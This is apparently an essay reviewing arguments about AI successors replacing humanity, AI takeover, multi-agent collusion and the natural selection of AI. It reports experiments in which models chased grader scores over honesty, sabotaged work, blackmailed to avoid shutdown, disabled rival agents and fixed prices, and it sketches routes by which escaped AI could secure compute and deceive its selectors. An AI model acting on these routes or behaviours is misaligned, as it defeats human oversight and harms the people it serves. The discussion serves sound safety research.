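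Medicine might fix what is wrong with people, which would undercut the claim that resources would do more good if they went to AI successors. Shiller thinks it would be easier to start afresh than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair, and notes that even perfected people would need food and a lot of land. His argument depends on how scarce resources are. Replacing people would do much less good if the machines could get their energy and materials from places where people don't live.

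Shiller also discusses the value of human diversity and grants that the successors could keep a small number of people to preserve it. This concession seems more important than Shiller suggests, because if a small human population would take so few resources, there isn't much reason to insist on extinction.

### Whether anyone would be there to enjoy it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels in which nobody is conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. It could have factories, laboratories and something that looked like conversation, but no one would enjoy any of it. By Shiller's argument, replacing people with such a society would be a disaster, because no one would be left to have any well-being.

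Shiller assumes that artificial minds can be conscious and defends this only briefly. If neurons control everything we do, and artificial parts can do what neurons do, then we could build a creature that behaves just as we do for the same reasons. It would be odd to deny that it had experiences like ours. Moravec illustrates the idea with a surgery in which the patient holds a button that switches from a patch of brain tissue to a simulation of it, and presses it repeatedly to check that nothing feels different.

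The button is a weaker test than it looks because the simulation sends the same signals as the tissue it replaces, so the patient would report no difference even if some experience had vanished. Even if the argument works, it applies only to machines that copy the brain closely, and an AI could become very capable by a quite different route. Moravec thought that robots would become aware once they had internal models of the world. He may be right, but such a model might also be useful to a machine that felt nothing.

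How much this uncertainty matters depends on the odds. The table assigns invented values of 1 to a continued human future, 5 to a civilisation of happy, conscious AIs, and 0 to an unconscious one. It multiplies each value by its probability, a method of weighing risks that not everyone accepts.

| Chance that the AIs are conscious | Keep people | Replace people now | Find out, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
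| 1% | 1 | 0.05 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 95% | 1 | 4.75 | 4.8 |

If AI successors had only a small chance of being good, replacing people with them would throw away almost everything. A defender could answer that the AIs might fill the galaxy and so be worth 1,000 instead of 5, which would make even a 1% chance look attractive. This is mostly an argument for doing the research first, because a civilisation that could last millions of years would lose very little by starting a century later.

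If the AIs are about as likely to be conscious as not, replacing people is better on average than keeping them, but there is an even chance that nobody would be left to enjoy anything. Finding out first whether the AIs would be conscious is better still, and it helps far more here than in the other two rows. If they are very likely to be conscious, there is less to find out about consciousness but more reason to worry about what they would feel, because conscious beings can suffer. A civilisation of miserable copies would be worse than one with no conscious beings, so its value would be below zero.

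We may never know whether the machines are conscious, and Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could. In that case, Shiller's concession about small human communities would be a useful safeguard. Leaving people a hundredth of the resources would reduce what the AIs could achieve by only about a hundredth, and it would keep some conscious life going if the machines felt nothing.

### Consent

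Nobody has asked the people now alive whether they want successors. Shiller's ban on force deals with the worst version of this objection, because nobody would die early and anyone who wanted children could have them. But humans would then go extinct only if almost everybody chose not to have children. If 1% of today's eight billion people and their descendants kept having enough children to replace themselves, about 80 million humans would remain. A voluntary succession would therefore probably leave a human minority, and removing it would require the force Shiller rejects.

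Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable, since people who can't prevent something haven't agreed to it. Sutton points out that most people already have no say over nuclear weapons or even their own governments, but most of them would consider that a problem.

A defender might say that no generation agrees to the next one, and that parents don't ask the neighbours for permission to have children. But the neighbours can still have children of their own, and the new children don't take over the world.

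Consent also matters to Shiller's claim that living people would lose little. Shiller argues that the last humans need not be lonely, because artificial descendants could keep them company. Teslo has a different complaint, that even the optimistic visions of the future leave people little room to decide things for themselves. Someone could mind that a great deal even if they were healthy, rich and in good company.

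### Why it matters which AI takes over

Shiller blames human failings on evolution, which favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made anyone happy. Designers could leave those traits out of the first artificial minds. But in a self-sustaining civilisation the AIs would make the next generation, and natural selection could favour versions that multiplied quickly but had worse lives. Moravec imagined that a mind running on a computer would reduce its own boredom to work longer. Competition might push such minds to reduce their playfulness or affection too, if these got in the way of work.

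Sutton expects design to replace replication, with AIs building other AIs whose workings they understand. This would help if the designers cared about well-being and controlled which designs spread. Otherwise, the designs that obtained the most computing power would still spread most. This problem is especially serious for Shiller's argument. He thinks the reasons for replacement are stronger because every later generation would benefit, but bad traits could last just as long as the benefits.

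So someone who thinks AI successors could be good has strong reasons to be choosy about them. Forethought, a research organisation, has published an argument for handing control to AIs that think about moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. It expects such AIs to be wiser and more virtuous than people, but rejects a future run by "whatever haphazard mix of humans and AIs emerges naturally". In Faggella's interview with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, the proposed successor is a wiser civilisation that uses AI, rather than whichever machine happens to win.

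Patel put a similar suggestion to Sutton, comparing AI to children. Parents can't plan their children's lives, but they can teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton doubted that there were universal values to teach. He distrusts many calls for AI safety because he sees them as calls for central control, and he would rather change the world that AIs live in so that cooperation makes sense for them. His approach still amounts to caring what the successors are like, although it leaves much more to chance.

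None of this gives people a reason to welcome an AI that takes power by deceiving or killing them. Doing so would show that the AI was capable, but not that it was conscious or happy, or that it would treat its own descendants better than it treated people.

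## The case that self-sustaining AI would take control from people

An AI could take control from people without hating them. It would only need a goal that people stood in the way of, and the ability to push them aside. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical literature, call this the Problem of Power-Seeking. For self-sustaining AI, the steps are:

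1. Training gives developers only imperfect control over an AI's goals, so some capable systems will have goals that people don't want.
2. More resources help with almost any goal, and an AI that people have switched off can't pursue any goal at all.
3. A capable AI with unwanted goals therefore has a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, and to behave well until it can do so safely.
4. While the AI needs people to keep it running, it also has a reason to keep the peace. Once it can sustain itself, that reason mostly disappears.
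5. Companies and governments will build such systems anyway, because they are useful and because rivals are building them.
6. With superior ability or sheer numbers, the AIs could win.
7. Therefore, self-sustaining AI might well take control from people and keep it.

Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat arguments of this kind as attempts to show that the danger is plausible, and estimates of its likelihood vary widely. In a 2023 survey that Salib and Goldstein (2026) cite in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, thousands of AI researchers gave a roughly 19% chance that people would lose control of advanced AI, causing extinction or something similarly bad. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the danger is much greater. An online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, calls it "overwhelmingly more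 likely that AI kills everyone", probably by consuming the Earth for resources while pursuing some other goal. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the prediction applies to superhuman AI built soon, with anything like today's methods and understanding.

### How an AI could end up with the wrong goals

Reinforcement learning makes a program more likely to repeat whatever behaviour scores well. This can fail when designers reward the wrong thing. Bales and colleagues describe a program that was supposed to win a boat race but was rewarded for points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting them. Training can also fail when the reward is right, because it can't cover every situation. Another program learned to gather apples, avoid monsters and pick up shields for protection. When researchers moved it to a world without monsters,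 it went on collecting shields.

A program that favors shields poses little danger, but the worry is that a much more capable system could have a similar flaw that tests might not reveal. A system that understood it was in training could behave well until its developers released it, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

Developers can decline to design dangerous systems, and companies have good commercial reasons not to cause a catastrophe, but this only helps if developers can see the problem coming. AI in general may not need goals, and the Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues proposed is designed to work without them. But a self-sustaining AI has to keep itself supplied with power and parts for years, and it is hard to see how it could do that without something that works like a goal.

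Some philosophers expect a highly intelligent AI to work out better goals for itself. Nick Bostrom disagrees, arguing in his orthogonality thesis that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Müller and Cannon accept the thesis if intelligence means only skill at finding means to an end. But they think an AI able to threaten humanity would need a richer intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its goals and change them. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without changing their goals in this way.

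Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a more up-to-date objection. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours in order to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would do this, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Unlike the boat program, language models are trained on so much human writing that they interpret requests the way people mean them.

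That is a real improvement, but it is possible to understand what people want without wanting it, as a con artist understands honesty without being honest. Thorstad's question also tested the model's answers rather than its actions, and recent experiments on models' actions are less reassuring.

### How much power an AI would want

Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain subgoals, such as gaining resources and staying switched on, are useful for a wide variety of goals. Self-improvement is usually listed as one of these subgoals, but that is doubtful. Peter Salib has argued that an AI might avoid improving itself because it couldn't be sure of controlling the improved version's goals. Making an exact copy of itself would carry less of this risk. But few people doubt that money and computing power are useful.

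Thorstad objects that the usefulness of power isn't enough to show that AIs would take control. Most people could use more money, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. The takeover argument depends on AIs pursuing power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Misalignment alone doesn't imply this. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. To be dangerous, an AI would have to care very little about whether it disempowered people, or care so much about something else that it would disempower them to get it.

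In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to show mathematically that AI agents would tend to seek power. They shuffled the values an agent assigns to different outcomes. Shutdown is a single outcome, while staying on leaves many outcomes open, so under most shuffles the agent does better by staying on. Thorstad replies that there are more ways to harm an old lady crossing the road than to help her, but that doesn't mean someone who helps her is lucky to have decent values. Upbringing and learning make some values much more likely than others, and training might do the same for AI.

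Thorstad also shows that counting outcomes can lead to an absurd conclusion. Suppose designers replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same reasoning implies that most agents would go there. Either Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger, or counting outcomes is a poor way to predict what an agent will do.

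*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a weaker version of the claim. It measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, or gambles over outcomes, that the agent can bring about. Whatever its goals, an agent that picks the option with the highest expected value by its own standards can't do worse in a position that offers everything another does and more. Often, though, two positions each offer something the other doesn't, and then it isn't clear which is more powerful.

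For example, suppose an agent can choose between two positions, and four outcomes are possible. In position A, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/6. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is happy with the other three prefers A, because it can rule out the bad outcome, which would still have a 1/6 chance in B. An agent that wants just one of the four prefers B, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. We can't predict the agent's choice without knowing something about its goals.

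Both agents would want absolute power, however, because it would let them choose the outcome. Tarsney concludes that power-seeking is most predictable when an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It is much less predictable in a world of many competing powers, where seeking more power is risky and even the strongest can't control everything. A self-sufficient AI population would be closer to absolute power than an AI that depends on human electricians, so the argument from power-seeking applies more strongly to it.

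Tarsney's result still assumes that we don't know the AI's goals, and Thorstad is right that real training doesn't choose goals at random. The dispute therefore depends largely on what goals current training methods produce.

### How AI systems behave now

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training teaches a model to seek high scores from its grader, the automated process that scores its work. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to do what they want behaves just like one that aims for a high score.

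The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. It made copies of earlier and later versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run. It trained some copies on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and others on documents with those preferences reversed. It then gave the models a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing the work and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor.

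| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, if grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, if grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought the grader wanted, and the choice was often explicit in its written reasoning. The same trend appeared, on average, across 14 coding tests in which the grader's supposed preferences were about minor details such as the style of quotation marks.

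These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the product people used. The invented documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since both sets reduced the number of promises the earlier version broke. But the experiment is good evidence that training can give a model an aim its developers didn't intend, and that more training can strengthen that aim. Højmark and colleagues point out that such an aim may be hard to remove, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets the highest score. Such a model would also give Thorstad the right answer about tumours. Some models went further and sided with users because they had recognised the experiment as a test.

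Wanting a high score is very different from wanting to rule the world. A reward-seeking AI has a reason to do roughly as it is told while a grader is watching. Problems arise when the grader makes mistakes, when the AI can seize control of the scoring, or when there is no grader. Self-sustaining AI could easily end up without a grader, and nobody knows what a system trained to please one would do then.

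Other evidence comes from AI systems working as agents. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code, mislabelling, assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers. Coaching whistleblowers might be well meant, as "misaligned" covers a wide range of behaviour. In experiments a year earlier, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

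Some incidents have involved real systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which its model Claude might have had internet access, and in July 2026 it disclosed three cases in which Claude had reached real systems. In August it found a fourth, from January, in records the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. Known cases are therefore rare, but Anthropic overlooked one even while looking for them. OpenAI has published cases too. At the Black Hat security conference in 2026, it showed the reasoning of an agent that used attack methods suggested by other agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says the agents had shared these methods on a message board, which helped them carry out the attack.

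According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), AI agents inside leading companies in early 2026 could plausibly have started small groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

This evidence supports the first step of the takeover argument fairly well, because developers clearly don't fully control what their systems do. It is weaker evidence that AI systems seek power. The blackmail experiments come closest to showing that, since the models acted to avoid shutdown, but researchers had constructed those situations.

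### Winning by numbers

Even an AI that wanted control would have to be able to get it. Many writers imagine a superintelligence that outwits everyone, but Karnofsky's argument on Cold Takes needs only AI that can do what a skilled person does at a computer. It rests on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first such system takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing used for training could then run the model for

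10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore run roughly 300 million copies for a year on the computers it already had.

The copies would number about 6% of the world's roughly 5 billion people of working age. Because copies don't sleep, they could work around the clock, which would add up to as many hours as 1.3 billion people working 40 hours a week. They could also earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so their numbers could soon reach the billions.

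People could still switch off the computers, so the AIs would need some that people couldn't shut down. Karnofsky suggests they might persuade or pay human allies to rent property and servers, or fool a company into thinking its machines were doing ordinary work. Caution about building AI wouldn't necessarily help, because if people ran only a few human-level AIs, the world would have a lot of spare computing power, and one escaped system could use it to run copies of itself.

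Some of these assumptions look different in 2026. Karnofsky supposed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. Salib and Goldstein report that OpenAI's Sam Altman expects AGI before 2029, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gives it a 50% chance by 2030. An earlier date weakens the argument, because a developer that needed less computing for training would have less available to run copies. If 10^28 operations were enough to train the AI, and each copy needed as much computing to run as before, the developer could run about 3 million copies instead of 300 million. Models that reason at length before acting also use more computing for each task, so the copies would do the work of fewer people. Three million tireless experts would still be a formidable workforce, but they couldn't overwhelm humanity by numbers until they had multiplied a great deal.

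Karnofsky also says little about how the AIs would work together, beyond suggesting that they could email each other. The evidence so far is mixed. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in 15 software projects. They built their own tools and began to specialise, but agents can mostly do this kind of work separately. When Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a fantasy game together, every game was bad. With two older models, the share of work that reached the finished program fell steeply as the group grew from 10 agents to 80. Later models did better mainly by avoiding each other's files, and only the newest, Sonnet 5, shared files extensively and still got most of its work accepted. A million copies would therefore be much weaker than a well-run organisation of a million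 people, at least for now.

The 266 flaws are also relevant to Karnofsky's assumption that computer systems are full of security holes that AI could exploit. AI can now find such holes in bulk. Defenders can use the same ability, and Anthropic already scans open-source software this way. Whether this makes escape easier depends on whether people fix the holes before an AI uses them.

### Whether trade would keep the peace

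Wars are expensive, and people with conflicting interests usually trade instead of killing each other. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could lead people and AIs to do the same by letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue. Companies already have these rights without being human or caring about us.

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, which makes an AI the property of its developer. The developer of a misaligned AI has strong reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the government would support the developer. An AI capable of resisting would have strong reason to resist before that happened. They represent this with the following payoffs, with people's payoff first in each pair.

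| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People leave AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

People and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If the AI leaves them alone, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving it alone. The same is true for the AI, so both attack and get 1,000, although both would have got 3,000 from peace.

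Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help much, because it already expects its developer to switch it off. Giving AIs a right not to be switched off is more promising, but Salib and Goldstein think it is too fragile. Such a right is a gift from people to AIs. Suppose controlling an obedient AI is worth 5,000 to people. If they gave the AI 1,500 of this, it would do better by obeying than by fighting, and people would still have more than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone. But if control is worth only 3,999, no gift works, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and people need to keep more than 3,000. People would also be tempted to take the gift back later, and the AI would know this.

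Trade is different because it creates gains that both sides can share. Without courts, a buyer might take the goods and refuse to pay, so the seller wouldn't deliver. An enforceable contract removes the gain from cheating, and both sides end up better off. An AI might, for example, supply a cancer treatment in return for computing power to use as it liked. The two sides couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because the victim of a breach might not survive to sue. But millions of ordinary trades could make peace more valuable to each side than winning a conflict.

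Whether self-sustaining AI would gain more from war with people than from trade depends heavily on how evenly matched the two sides are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that peaceful trade would produce 20,000 units of value, split evenly between them. War would destroy part of this value, through damage and the loss of a trading partner, and the winner would take the rest.

| | AI's chance of winning | Value left after war | AI's expected gain from war | AI's gain from peace |
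|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar strength | 50% | 8,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| AI much stronger | 95% | 18,000 | 17,100 | 10,000 |

People and the AI both prefer peace by a wide margin when they are similar in strength, but a much stronger AI does better by attacking, because it wins quickly and loses little by going without human labour.

Peace might survive if people accepted a smaller share. In the second case they could expect only 900 from a war, so both sides would prefer any deal that left people with between 900 and 2,900 to fighting. But the width of that range equals the value that war would destroy, here 2,000, and it shrinks as people become less useful and easier to defeat.

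A gap that people can see coming may be dangerous even before it opens. If people expect to end up with at most 2,900, they may prefer to fight while they still have an even chance, which is worth 4,000 to them. The AI may foresee this and strike first. Salib and Goldstein discuss this problem as the "Thucydides Trap", after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. They think trade avoids the trap because it benefits both sides. On these numbers, trade does so only while the gains from peace in the meantime outweigh the later loss.

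Salib and Goldstein accept that a sufficiently powerful AI might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. Their argument covers AI of roughly human ability, with wide margins on either side, and they expect comparative advantage to keep people useful long after that. But as with the cook and the robot, a trade can benefit both sides and still be worth less to the AI than the land and energy that people use.

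AI rights might keep the peace while AIs and people are equals, but they might also widen the gap between them. An AI that can own property can save and invest, and it has no rent or children to pay for. If AIs reinvest more of their income than people do, peaceful trade will make them steadily richer relative to the people they trade with.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect trade to save anyone. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, another supplement to their book, they write that humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem". They also think AI is unlikely to care about people even a little. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that even an indifferent AI would destroy life on Earth.

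Other writers find this too confident, because people share the planet with many species they could wipe out. People protect bees because bees are useful, and mostly leave jellyfish alone because exterminating them isn't worth the effort. The comparison is only partly comforting, because people have also wiped out many species they had nothing against, usually by clearing their habitats.

A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* estimated that killing everyone might gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay its plans by about a month. Even very slight concern for people could outweigh such a small gain. The commenter still thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions. People would be under the AI's control even if it spared them, so the argument from small gains counts against extinction more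 than against takeover.

### Whether AI systems would check one another

If many AI systems exist, with different owners and goals, perhaps none of them could take over because the others would stop it. Tarsney's analysis gives this some support, since seeking power is less attractive when many others are strong enough to resist. Karnofsky replies on Cold Takes that AIs with different goals might still cooperate against people, in which case the danger would depend on their combined strength. The balance would protect people only if some of the AIs sided with them against the others.

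In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that gave three copies of a Claude model conflicting tasks. Anthropic told each copy to rewrite the same program in a different language, without mentioning the others. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly stopped the others' work. One disguised its software as a competitor's.

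How these contests ended depended greatly on the model. In 120 runs per model, most contests between copies of the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the rest, or never ended. Copies of the newer Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time. But the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so greater capability didn't simply make agents gentler.

Neither result is quite what a balance of power requires. In the fights, the agents did restrain each other, but they damaged the system they were all supposed to be improving. In many of the truces, they cleaned up the damage and asked a human to step in, which is what an owner would want. But some Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. The losers gave up the task their users had set them, and the agent using Rust had looked for measures that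 seemed neutral but would favour Rust. AIs that are good at making peace with each other may do so on terms that no person has approved.

A pricing experiment is more worrying because the agents had a common interest against their customers. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel of communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Banning communication between AIs might therefore not stop them from cooperating.

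In a case outside the laboratory game, OpenAI agents shared methods of attack, and the Cooperative AI Foundation notes that there is no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the group. Having many agents present gave no protection because none of them acted as a check.

Copies of one model tend to think alike, which is part of the difficulty. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently named their part of the project "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents sharing a job queue all kept repeating their requests to get in, and the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. Salib and Goldstein suggest that millions of copies with the same goals, if they can coordinate, are best treated as a single actor. An AI that monitors a copy of itself may also share the flaw it is supposed to catch.

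Similarity would be an advantage if the shared goals were good, since a well-aligned model would have well-aligned copies. AIs from different developers should also differ more than the copies in these experiments, which all came from one company. A bank, for example, could have one firm's model check the work of another's. But the pricing agents needed only a shared interest in high prices to collude. Models from rival companies could share that interest too, and if step 2 of the takeover argument is right, they could also share an interest in not being switched off.

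## The case that natural selection would make AI harmful

AI systems could become harmful to people even if nobody gave them bad goals. Suppose many systems can copy themselves freely. Some spend part of their income and computing power on helping people, while others spend everything on making more copies. The systems that don't help will multiply faster, and their descendants will make up a growing share of the population. This can happen even if none of them dislikes people or wants to spread.

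A small difference in growth is enough. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that helpful systems multiply 1.8-fold per generation and selfish ones 2-fold, starting with 99 helpful systems for every selfish one. The number of selfish systems per helpful one then grows by a factor of 2/1.8, or about 1.11, in each generation. The two lineages are equal when

(2/1.8)^n = 99,

which gives n ≈ 43.6, so the selfish systems draw level after about 44 generations.

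| Generation | Selfish share of all systems |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 22 | 9% |
| 44 | 51% |
| 66 | 91% |
| 88 | 99% |

If a generation took a week, selfish systems would make up less than a tenth of all systems after five months, but more than half after ten months. The helpful systems keep multiplying too, so at first their share falls while their number grows. Once computers and electricity run short, whatever the selfish systems gain leaves less for the helpful ones and for people.

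The result depends on the two growth rates, which people can change. If people deleted more than a tenth of the selfish copies in each generation, the selfish systems would multiply by less than 1.8 (2 × 0.9) per generation and lose their advantage. Paying helpful systems well enough would have the same effect. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether people would keep control of which systems multiply.

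### From market competition to evolvable AI

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made a version of this argument in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich explain it in detail in *The Selfish Machine?* before criticising it. Hendrycks thinks that ordinary business competition will meet the conditions for natural selection even if no AI escapes, because developers keep and copy the features of successful systems. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. It can also produce altruism, but mainly towards relatives or others who can return the favour, and Hendrycks doubts that people would be related to a far more capable AI or able to return its favours. AI generations could also be short enough for complex new traits to appear very quickly.

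In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels wrote about evolvable AI in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, defines it as systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". They think it may emerge soon from current research. Some developers already improve prompts and models by making many variants and keeping the best.

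Like Farmer and Belin, the three researchers expect AI to evolve much faster than living things, partly because it could redesign its offspring on purpose. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says an AI could also pass on whatever it had learned to its descendants, which organisms mostly can't do. It might also identify abilities it lacked and find code for them on the internet. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics by picking up genes from quite different bacteria.

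Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think an AI could be dangerous without general intelligence. One of their examples is the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals even though it has no brain. An AI lineage could also harm people just by using up things they need. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports another of their examples, the ancient bacteria whose photosynthesis changed the atmosphere and made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. The bacteria are the better example of a catastrophe, because rabies has never come close to wiping out mammals.

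They mainly distinguish between a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, and an "ecosystem" scenario, in which systems spread if they are good at spreading. Researchers have watched the ecosystem scenario in small simulations for decades. In Tierra, a simulated world that Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, small programs competed for memory and processing time. Some evolved into parasites that used their neighbours' copying code instead of carrying their own. Their hosts evolved resistance, and then other programs evolved to exploit the parasites.

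Müller and colleagues consider breeding the safer scenario, but still unsafe. Farmers have bred cows for milk and maize for large ears, traits that don't help them escape human control, but developers breed AI for intelligence, which might. Imperfect control also favours AI that can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

The earlier example shows how this could happen. Suppose people delete 20% of the selfish copies in each generation. The selfish systems then multiply only 1.6-fold, more slowly than the helpful ones. But suppose one system in a million is selfish and good at hiding, so that people delete only 5% of its copies. That lineage multiplies 1.9-fold and would equal the helpful systems in number after about 256 generations. If people kept the same detection methods during that time, they would have bred a selfish AI that was hard to detect.

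Szathmáry fears a new "major transition", a change on the scale of the first multicellular life, in which evolvable AI replaces people or at least dominates them. Open Forum's article praises the biology in the PNAS paper but questions whether such a transition has begun, because growing complexity and cooperation also occur in ordinary evolution. The PNAS paper itself notes that people still maintain the machines and that most experiments are run in closed test environments.

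### Dogs and wolves

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but dogs meet them too. Breeders often chose gentle, obedient dogs to have puppies, and a dog that bit people was likely to be killed or kept from breeding. So selection doesn't favour selfishness in general. Hendrycks reaches the opposite conclusion only by switching from a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, to a narrow one in which nobody does the choosing.

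By this standard today's AI is domesticated, since people decide which models to train, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated doesn't mean safe. People breed fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI to kill, but the danger would then come from what the breeders wanted.

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that AI development closely resembles evolution in the wild. Wild species mostly change by small steps and inherit from a few parents, while engineers copy ideas from competitors and sometimes start afresh. Customers also choose products for reasons, so market competition isn't blind the way natural selection is. They compare AI with aviation, another risky technology that companies sell in a competitive market.

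Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that this assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and a company that wants a harmless product can't stop a later user from selecting for addictiveness or skill at attacking computers. Boudry replied in *Domesticated, not feral*, a July 2026 letter to PNAS that condenses his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* In the essay, he points out that thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs for different purposes, with no central office in charge, which made the crops and dogs less likely to all turn out the same way.

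That is a good answer to the claim that AI in general will become selfish, but it is less reassuring about the worst case. If thousands of people breed AI for different purposes, someone is more likely to breed an AI that copies itself and hides, and its descendants could spread after a single release.

Boudry also denies that selecting for intelligence makes AI harder to control. Programmers have selected chess programs for decades, and the programs now beat every grandmaster without resisting human control. But a chess program can act only on a chessboard. An AI that developers select for running a business or defending a network learns to deal with people and computers, and these skills would be useful for escaping control.

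Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, supports Boudry's side with a different argument. Living things die unless they keep repairing and feeding themselves, and evolution has given them drives that help them do it. A language model, by contrast, produces text for someone else and takes its goals from the user's prompt. Heylighen concludes that such models have no urge to survive or dominate, and that the real problem is getting them to properly apply the values they have absorbed from human writing.

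This may be right about a chatbot, but it is much less reassuring about self-sustaining AI. A self-funding agent has to keep finding money for its servers, and agents that fail disappear. According to Heylighen, living things acquired their drives under similar conditions.

The domestication argument has the same limit, because Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction. An AI that copies itself without permission is no longer domesticated. They say it would have "gone feral" and that this could be a grave danger. Boudry thinks it plausible that someone will eventually release such a system, by accident or on purpose. Both sides therefore agree that selection among free-living AI systems would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and how bad it would be.

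### Breeding an AI that deceives its breeders

Domestication works only if breeders can tell which animals are gentle. Farmers can do this because aggressive bulls don't pretend to be gentle. A deceptively aligned AI would pretend to be safe until it was deployed, so developers could select it by mistake.

Deception matters more if deceptive variants can persist and multiply, as Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows how this could happen even when people control reproduction. In the model, each AI designs its successors, and people decide how much computing power each of them gets. Because an AI may redesign its successor completely, Harris represents evolution as a branching tree of programs that never returns to an earlier design. Biologists, by contrast, usually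 assume that mutations are small and reversible.

Long-run outcomes depend on how well a system's whole line of descendants does, rather than how well the system itself does. Success doesn't have to increase over time, since a brilliant AI could design poor successors. But Harris proves that the population will approach the highest reachable level of success if success has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a successor that keeps its own design unchanged from then on. The second condition prevents the population from losing a good design once one appears.

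Natural selection would favor whatever traits earn an AI system computing power. If people score the systems and give more computing power to those with higher scores, a system can earn it by misleading the scorers as well as by having real ability.

| System | Real ability | Points from misleading the judges | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able and honest | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Less able and deceptive | 8 | 3 | 11 |
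| Able and deceptive | 10 | 3 | 13 |

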